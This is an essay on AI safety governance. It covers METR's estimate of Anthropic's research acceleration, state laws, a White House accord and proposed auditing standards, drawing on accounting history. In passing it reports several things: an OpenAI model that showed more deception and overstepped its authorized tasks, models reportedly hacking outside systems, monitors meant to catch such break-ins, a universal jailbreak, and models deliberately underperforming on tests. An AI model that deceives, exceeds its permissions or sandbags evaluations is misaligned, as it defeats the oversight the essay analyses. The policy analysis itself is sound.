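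METR also made its own estimate. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to the company's models.

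It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, on tasks with a clear measure of success. The main evidence was an index that combines scores on many tests. The index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

These ranges run from well below two to well above it, so the measurement could not show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index rose by 10 points a year in METR's baseline period and now rises by 20, a speed-up of a factor of two. Anthropic's threshold, however, refers to the period before AI contributed much to research. If AI was already helping in 2025, and the index had risen by only 8 points a year before that,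 the factor is 2.5.

Someone also has to decide how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR guessed about 80 percent, with substantial uncertainty. If progress has doubled, this guess implies that without AI it would have been about 1.2 times its earlier rate. Anthropic's wording requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI, so the estimate would probably satisfy it. A stricter framework might require AI to double progress by itself, and the same evidence would not meet that requirement.

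In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. The two organizations were fairly close on the danger and on the figure compared with that threshold. They disagreed about what Anthropic should have told the public about a figure so near the threshold.

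METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not examine it for themselves. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable worry, and shareholders do not see an auditor's working papers either. But a financial auditor follows published standards, while METR had to devise much of its own method.

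METR had more freedom in its November assessment than in a review it had published two weeks earlier. In November it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. In the earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained that they had relied solely on the company's internal report and that Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing.

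Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In early November it wrote in its S-1, the registration document that companies file with the SEC, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10 Anthropic amended the S-1 to report that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

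The threshold covers progress that Anthropic observes or expects, so this statement is consistent with the August report if the company's expectations changed in between. Outsiders can check observed progress against data, but expected progress depends much more on the company's own judgment. The Securities Act of 1933 gives Anthropic a reason to report its position honestly, because investors can sue over a materially false statement in an S-1, but it does not help investors decide whether a factor of two is the right threshold.

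### The model OpenAI held back

Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's own standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

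This is good evidence that a company will sometimes obey a criterion it wrote for itself, even when a competitor may gain from the delay, but it is a single case. The next day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The same managers can follow a standard one month and overrule it another if nobody outside the company can hold them to it.

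In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. To know whether the new model was safer or had faced an easier test, an outsider would need the test, the pass mark and both models' results. A customer comparing GPT-6.2 with a rival's model would also need the rival's results on the same test.

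### What the states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. They must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

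The Act defines the harm that developers must consider. One example is a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon and so materially contributes, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. But each developer chooses its own thresholds and tests for judging whether a model could do this. George O. May's 1932 scheme for company accounts worked in much the same way, although his committee could not impose fines.

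New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. An office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers and publish annual reports. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither state requires an outside audit of a developer's safety claims.

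In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal funds. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, expected the effort to face legal hurdles. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so developers still have to prepare for both the state laws and their possible removal.

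### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start".

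The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

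Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the outside auditor's task, which is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides how they are intended to operate. Suppose one developer designs a monitor to catch 99 percent of its model's attempts to enter other systems, and another designs one to catch 80 percent. If both monitors perform as designed, both auditors can give a favorable report, even though the first monitor would miss 1 of every 100 attempts and the second would miss 20.

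On December 3 the signatories agreed on dates with the government's AI task force. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, the companies will have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to the White House, quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. They will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

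The auditors are thus due a month before the standards. That may not matter much, since the auditors will need time to learn how the companies work. More importantly, "internal standards" could mean six separate sets. The companies also agreed in September to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could eventually produce a common set, but either way the companies would be writing the criteria for their own audits.

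The government has chosen to supervise the companies' standards rather than draft them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and helps run its working group on the accord. He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he is familiar with its reliance on the FASB. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February, about two weeks after the companies' standards are due. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and did not discuss new laws or rules.

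It is also unclear who can serve as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define an auditor's qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Another auditor, writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both work for firms that sell this kind of assessment and would probably gain from rules that favored established auditors. The point about scope is still correct, because nobody could learn from a favorable report on a company's password controls whether its model can help build a weapon.

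### Who could write common standards?

Several organizations already do part of the work.

| Body | Who controls it | Main funding | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members, which are large AI developers | Its members | None beyond what members accept |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US Commerce Department | Federal budget | Tests models under voluntary agreements |
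| International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | National standards bodies | Membership fees and sales of standards | None, unless a law or contract requires its standards |
| METR | Its own board | Donations | Publishes findings, on terms agreed with the developer |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum has the experts and can get the companies' agreement, so it could probably produce a standard fastest. But because its members are the companies themselves, it would be even less independent than the old Committee on Accounting Procedure, whose members worked for the firms that audited companies.

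CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (AI Law Wiki, 2026) and does not depend on the developers for money. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements* describes these as an expansion of earlier agreements. The companies take part voluntarily, so CAISI needs their goodwill to see unreleased models.

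The government's formal powers are limited too. Under an order Trump signed in June, developers can give security agencies early access to models, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the agencies gain no authority to approve or block a release. In practice the government can do more. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and an analysis in *Lawfare* in October called the result a de facto licensing system. Defense One (2026) reports that the June order also calls for a classified testing process to decide which models the framework covers. Secrecy may stop developers from training models to beat the tests, but it leaves customers and outside researchers unable to judge how good the tests are.

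ISO has the most established procedure for reaching agreement among many countries and industries. It published its main AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. A company can earn certification by showing that it has suitable procedures for managing AI, but the standard does not set a level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

METR is the most independent of the four in that it took no money from the company it assessed. But it can examine only what a developer lets it see, and regular audits of six companies would take far more work than the few dozen working weeks it spent at one. It would also be awkward for METR to both write the criteria for everyone and judge companies against them, because nobody would be left to check whether the criteria worked.

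The AICPA, the institute that ran the two old accounting bodies, has also entered the field. Desai reports that it now offers a joint service with a company called AIUC. The service combines SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's controls over areas such as data security, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It gives auditors a written standard to work from, but it seems meant to serve businesses buying agents rather than to address the catastrophic risks in the developers' frameworks.

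### Competitors in one room

If developers write the standards together, they may face an antitrust problem. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, which includes xAI. The subscribers claimed that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said safety work did not have to wait for one.

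The suit concerns public statements, and an allegation is not proof that the companies agreed on anything. But eleven days later, three of the defendants and the head of the fourth signed an accord that commits them to meet regularly to discuss standards. Their lawyers will probably want to control what they say at those meetings.

Some shared criteria carry more antitrust risk than others. Developers could agree on how to measure deception, publish their results and still compete for the best score. American courts usually weigh the benefits of technical standards like this against any harm to competition. An agreement not to release any model above a certain score is harder to defend, because it keeps products off the market. It may also do more for safety, since a developer that holds back alone can lose customers to one that does not.

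In November, in *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the problem. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The government is well placed to offer it because one of the task force's leaders is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). With such guidance, the companies would know what the Commission was unlikely to challenge, but private customers could still sue.

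## What does the accounting record imply for AI safety criteria?

Several people have proposed an AI counterpart to GAAP, the FASB or the financial audit. Most use the modern system as their model, but the decades before 1973 may offer a more useful one. AI developers in 2026, much like companies in the early 1930s, choose their own methods while outsiders begin to check the results.

### Proposals that borrow from accounting

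Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside experts to verify developers' safety claims using confidential information. They think financial auditing shows that outsiders can examine a company's secrets safely, and that standard measures help people compare risks across organizations. They also warn that auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients failed badly at Enron and Wirecard, and that the public tends to believe an audit rules out fraud. They therefore propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB, with government approval of its standards. Many of them work for organizations that assess AI and could gain from more auditing, but they acknowledge that audits need meaningful standards to test companies against.

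Others focus on who should write those standards. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) cites the FASB as one model for a permanent board that would keep its standards up to date. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, asks what AI inspectors are "inspecting against". He wants a written standard and a corps of auditors, and says accounting solved this problem fifty years ago. His main example is the international accounting board, which the profession ran as its own club until 2001, when its members became full-time and left their firms. He says the FASB has the same design. But the FASB later backed down on how to account for oil wells, stock options and bank losses, so accounting solved the problem only in part.

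In *One Year Later*, O'Reilly (2025) hopes for "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles" based on measures that companies already use to run their businesses. NTIA, an agency in the US Commerce Department, also considered the comparison with accounting. In *Financial Assurance* (2024), it judged the accounting system "relatively effective" while noting that it has critics. PwC, which has a commercial interest as an audit firm, told the agency to treat financial reporting as the gold standard.

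AI companies prefer another model from finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body of this kind in July 2026 (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring one (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body would examine models before release and monitor them afterward, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026). It would therefore do the auditor's job as well as the standard-setter's. Wheat's group considered a similar arrangement for accounting in 1972 and rejected it.

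Except where a writer is named, the lessons below are inferences from the accounting history, not claims that these writers have made.

### Disclosure without comparison

California's law relies on disclosure, as George O. May's 1932 scheme for company accounts did. Two developers can therefore comply with the law and still publish results that nobody can compare.

A law that sets a numerical threshold can still leave room for choice about what to count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that unclear rules for counting computing power create loopholes. Suppose a law applies to models that use more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ to train a model and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ to generate the training data. The law applies only if the operations used to generate the data count. Accountants face a similar question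 when they decide which costs to count against this year's profit.

Comparability may matter less for AI than for shares. An investor has to choose between companies, but a government may only need to know whether each model is too dangerous to release. It could judge each developer's framework separately, but it would still need its own idea of what is adequate, and comparing developers is one of the few ways to form one.

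### One model, four scores

Suppose a standard-setter adopts this criterion: "Before releasing a model, a developer must test whether it can carry out a serious cyberattack, and report whether it reaches a dangerous level." Two developers have identical models and use the same test of 100 tasks. With invented numbers, the model could get any of these scores:

| Version tested | One attempt, no tools | Specialists with tools |
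|---|---|---|
| With safeguards | 15 | 30 |
| Without safeguards | 30 | 60 |

Developer A tests the version it plans to sell, makes one attempt at each task and reports a score of 15. Developer B removes the safeguards, has specialists build tools for the model and reports a score of 60. If both set the threshold for danger at 50, only B's model counts as dangerous. If both had measured 60 but A had set its threshold at 70, A could still have reported that its model was below it.

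Both developers can defend their choices. Customers will use the version with safeguards, but some may get past them. Gadinis mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general method of doing so, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. The amount of testing effort matters because a model's abilities depend on the system around it, as OpenAI emphasizes in its guidance on outside testing (described in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*). One attempt without tools is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do, while a month of specialist work may exaggerate the danger from a novice.

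A tighter criterion might read: "The developer must report scores with and without safeguards, after at least 400 hours of work by specialists using a standard set of tools. It must state the hours, tools and number of attempts, compare both scores with the common threshold, and repeat the test after any change that could raise either score." Both developers would then report about 30 and 60. The last requirement also covers changes outside the model itself. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* gives the example of a developer that changes the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) after an audit, which may change the risk the model poses.

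It would help if others could rerun the test. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share their test results, including code and data, with governments, independent experts and other participating developers. An expert could then apply B's methods to A's test.

The tighter criterion still has gaps. Specialists can work for 400 hours without trying very hard, and developers have a reason to stop at 400. Manheim and colleagues warn that limits tend to become targets, and that models may learn the test from their training data, so the standard-setter would have to keep some tasks secret and replace them. Brundage and colleagues also expect models to become more likely to score badly on purpose, a problem auditors don't face when they count steel in a warehouse.

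Models with equal scores can also pose different risks. A model with 100 million users may be more dangerous than an identical one available to only ten vetted customers. The common score should therefore be only the first part of a safety assessment.

### Auditors without a standard

In 1934 auditors began certifying that accounts followed "accepted principles" that nobody had fully listed. The AI companies in the White House accord are similarly due to hire auditors a month before they have even their own minimum standards. Desai points out that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments with "vastly different levels of rigor".

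Even so, early audits can be useful. Auditors in the 1930s could catch errors, and their need for something to cite helped produce the first accounting bulletins. AI auditors may likewise learn which criteria they need by trying to work without them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures rather than just check the ones a company has chosen.

The 1934 certificate misled readers mainly because its wording implied that a standard existed. AI auditors can avoid this by reporting what they tested and found, without declaring that a model is safe. Manheim and colleagues favor this kind of audit, in which the auditor establishes the facts and leaves regulators to decide what to require. They also want developers to publish the confidentiality agreements that auditors sign, so readers know what an auditor may have had to leave out.

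### Writing down what companies already do

Paul Grady's 1965 inventory of accepted accounting principles recorded practice so faithfully that companies could use it to defend almost any common method. An AI standards body could create the same problem if it started from developers' own frameworks. Developers that used the same weak test could each defend it by pointing to the others.

Some writers see basing standards on existing practice as a strength. O'Reilly approves of how accountants standardized methods that businesses already used. Gadinis says the European Union's AI Act copied AI firms' own system "almost intact". Developers know more than anyone else about testing their models, so a standard based on their work is more likely to be practical.

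AI practices may also be easier to change than accounting methods were. FIFO and LIFO were decades old by 1965, while most AI safety tests have existed for only a few years. This is a good reason to collect current practices soon and reject weak ones before companies build products and legal defenses around them. The body would need clear authority to reject weak practices, because the old accounting committee often recognized a poor method but lacked the votes to ban it.

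### A regulator that backs the standard

The SEC defeated the Accounting Principles Board's rule on the investment credit in 1963 by accepting a second method. A private AI standard would be just as weak if the government accepted models that failed it. It could also lose force if officials blocked models that passed, because developers have less reason to meet a published standard if officials may apply a different, secret one. The advocacy group ARI says the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

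Making the regulator independent of the president has become harder. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held that the president can fire a federal trade commissioner over policy disagreements. Lawfare concludes that this rules out an independent federal AI commission. Gadinis sees the ruling as a reason to rely on a private board. But the FASB, which is a private board, gets much of its authority from the SEC, and by his account the SEC now also answers to the White House. A private AI board would have the same problem if it needed an agency's endorsement.

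Congress is considering another approach in the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill would require independent audits and create a national standard for reporting catastrophic risk. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill sets a 180-day deadline for regulations without authorizing funds for the new office or giving it hiring powers. The SEC left accounting rules to the profession partly because it was short of staff.

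A private standard might not need a regulator if customers and insurers insisted on it. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories. Companies pay for its certification because people may avoid products without it. Buyers have a reason to insist on a certified heater, since a faulty one could burn down their own house. But a customer who buys access to an AI model may lose nothing if the model helps a stranger build a weapon. Customers will probably pay for reliability, but they are less likely to pay enough to prevent catastrophes that would mostly hurt other people.

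### What independence does not remove

The FASB's members gave up their jobs and clients, but companies went to Congress instead, and the board retreated over stock options in 1995. An AI board with salaried members could face the same pressure. Six large developers would find it easier to coordinate their lobbying than thousands of listed companies did.

The checkers' incentives matter too. Fathom reports that Anthropic has called for pooled funding of evaluators and for safeguards against developers choosing lenient ones. The FRONTIER Act would use licensed private verifiers. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that competition would keep their quality high, since no developer wants a verifier that charges more or is known to be slow or incompetent. But a thorough verifier may well be slow and expensive, so competition could also discourage thoroughness. The Commerce Department's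 power to revoke licenses for biased or shoddy work would counter that pressure, if officials used it.

Legal status also gives limited protection. In June 2025, the CFA Institute (2025) wrote to senators about budget bill provisions that would transfer the PCAOB, the body that Brundage and colleagues suggest copying.

Full independence may also erode members' expertise faster in AI than it did in accounting. An accountant who left practice in 1973 would still have understood inventory methods at the end of a five-year term, but an AI researcher who leaves a developer could be out of date within a year or two. Shorter terms would help, but members who expected to return to a developer soon might be reluctant to offend it.

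### Acting before agreeing on the theory

The Accounting Principles Board failed for years to agree on basic principles, while the FASB issued its rule on research costs before it had a conceptual framework. An AI standards body that waited for an agreed theory of safe AI could wait a long time. According to a foreword to O'Reilly's essay, his project struggled to find a standard language for AI disclosures and "didn't get very far initially".

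A mistaken AI standard could do more damage than a mistaken accounting rule. The inventory methods FIFO and LIFO eventually give the same total profit if a firm sells all its stock. A test that misses a dangerous ability could lead a developer to release a model that causes deaths, which no later adjustment would reverse. This is a strong reason to be careful about rules that certify a model as safe, but a much weaker reason to delay rules about what developers must measure and report, since people can use those figures without agreeing on a theory.

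### Forty-one years

The FASB opened 41 years after May's letter to the stock exchange. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the best. By that definition, the whole frontier could be replaced about 40 times in 41 years. The comparison below assumes that a developer releases a new leading model every three months, a plausible pace in 2026.

| Process | Time | New models in that time |
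|---|---|---|
| May's letter to the exchange's circular on the five principles | 4 months | 1 |
| FRONTIER Act deadline for regulations | 180 days | 2 |
| Opening of the FASB to its standard on research costs | 15 months | 5 |
| First merger study authorized to Opinion No. 16 | 128 months | 42 |
| May's letter to the opening of the FASB | 41 years | About 160 |

The 41 years are a poor estimate of how long AI standards must take. Accountants produced five useful rules within months because the rules banned abuses that few people would defend. They took much longer when companies had a lot to lose, as with mergers. Congress can move quickly too. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, although a bill is far from a working standard.

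Counting models also exaggerates the problem, because a new model does not make every rule obsolete. A requirement to state which version the developer tested could last for decades, while a list of test tasks might last only months. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks. A standard-setter could therefore use a slow public process for the lasting requirements and a faster one for the tests and thresholds.

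### Rules or principles?

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) considered how specific AI regulation should be. A principle might say that AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require a particular test. They recommended starting mainly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers applied them, and adding more rules over time. They assumed that people understood the risks poorly, that many safety practices were new, and that regulators were better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accepted that more rules might be better if these assumptions were wrong.

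Accounting history supports the condition about oversight. Companies stretched the general criteria in the 1957 bulletin on mergers, and their auditors and the SEC let them. The detailed rules that followed were harder to stretch, though they had other problems.

The assumptions of 2024 are now somewhat weaker because developers have published frameworks and test results, and outsiders have experience reviewing them. In September 2026, OpenAI itself called for common measurements and incident reporting protocols in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. ARI would hold each developer's framework to federal minimum standards, and Brundage and colleagues want a standard audit process in which auditors can still choose their methods. These proposals all combine fixed requirements with some room for judgment.

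The worked example suggests that rules about measurement should be detailed, because a developer that can choose which version to test, how much effort to put into the test and what threshold to apply can largely choose its result. It also suggests that requirements for safeguards can stay more general for now, because better safeguards may appear at any time and a rule that names today's method could discourage developers from adopting them.

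Thresholds are the hardest case, because they need to be exact but may soon be wrong. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. A standard-setter could likewise let thresholds expire after a year unless it votes to renew them. The three inventory methods that accountants accepted in 1947 had no such expiry date. Annual votes would give developers a chance to lobby for weaker thresholds every year, so an old threshold should probably stay in force until the standard-setter agrees on a replacement.
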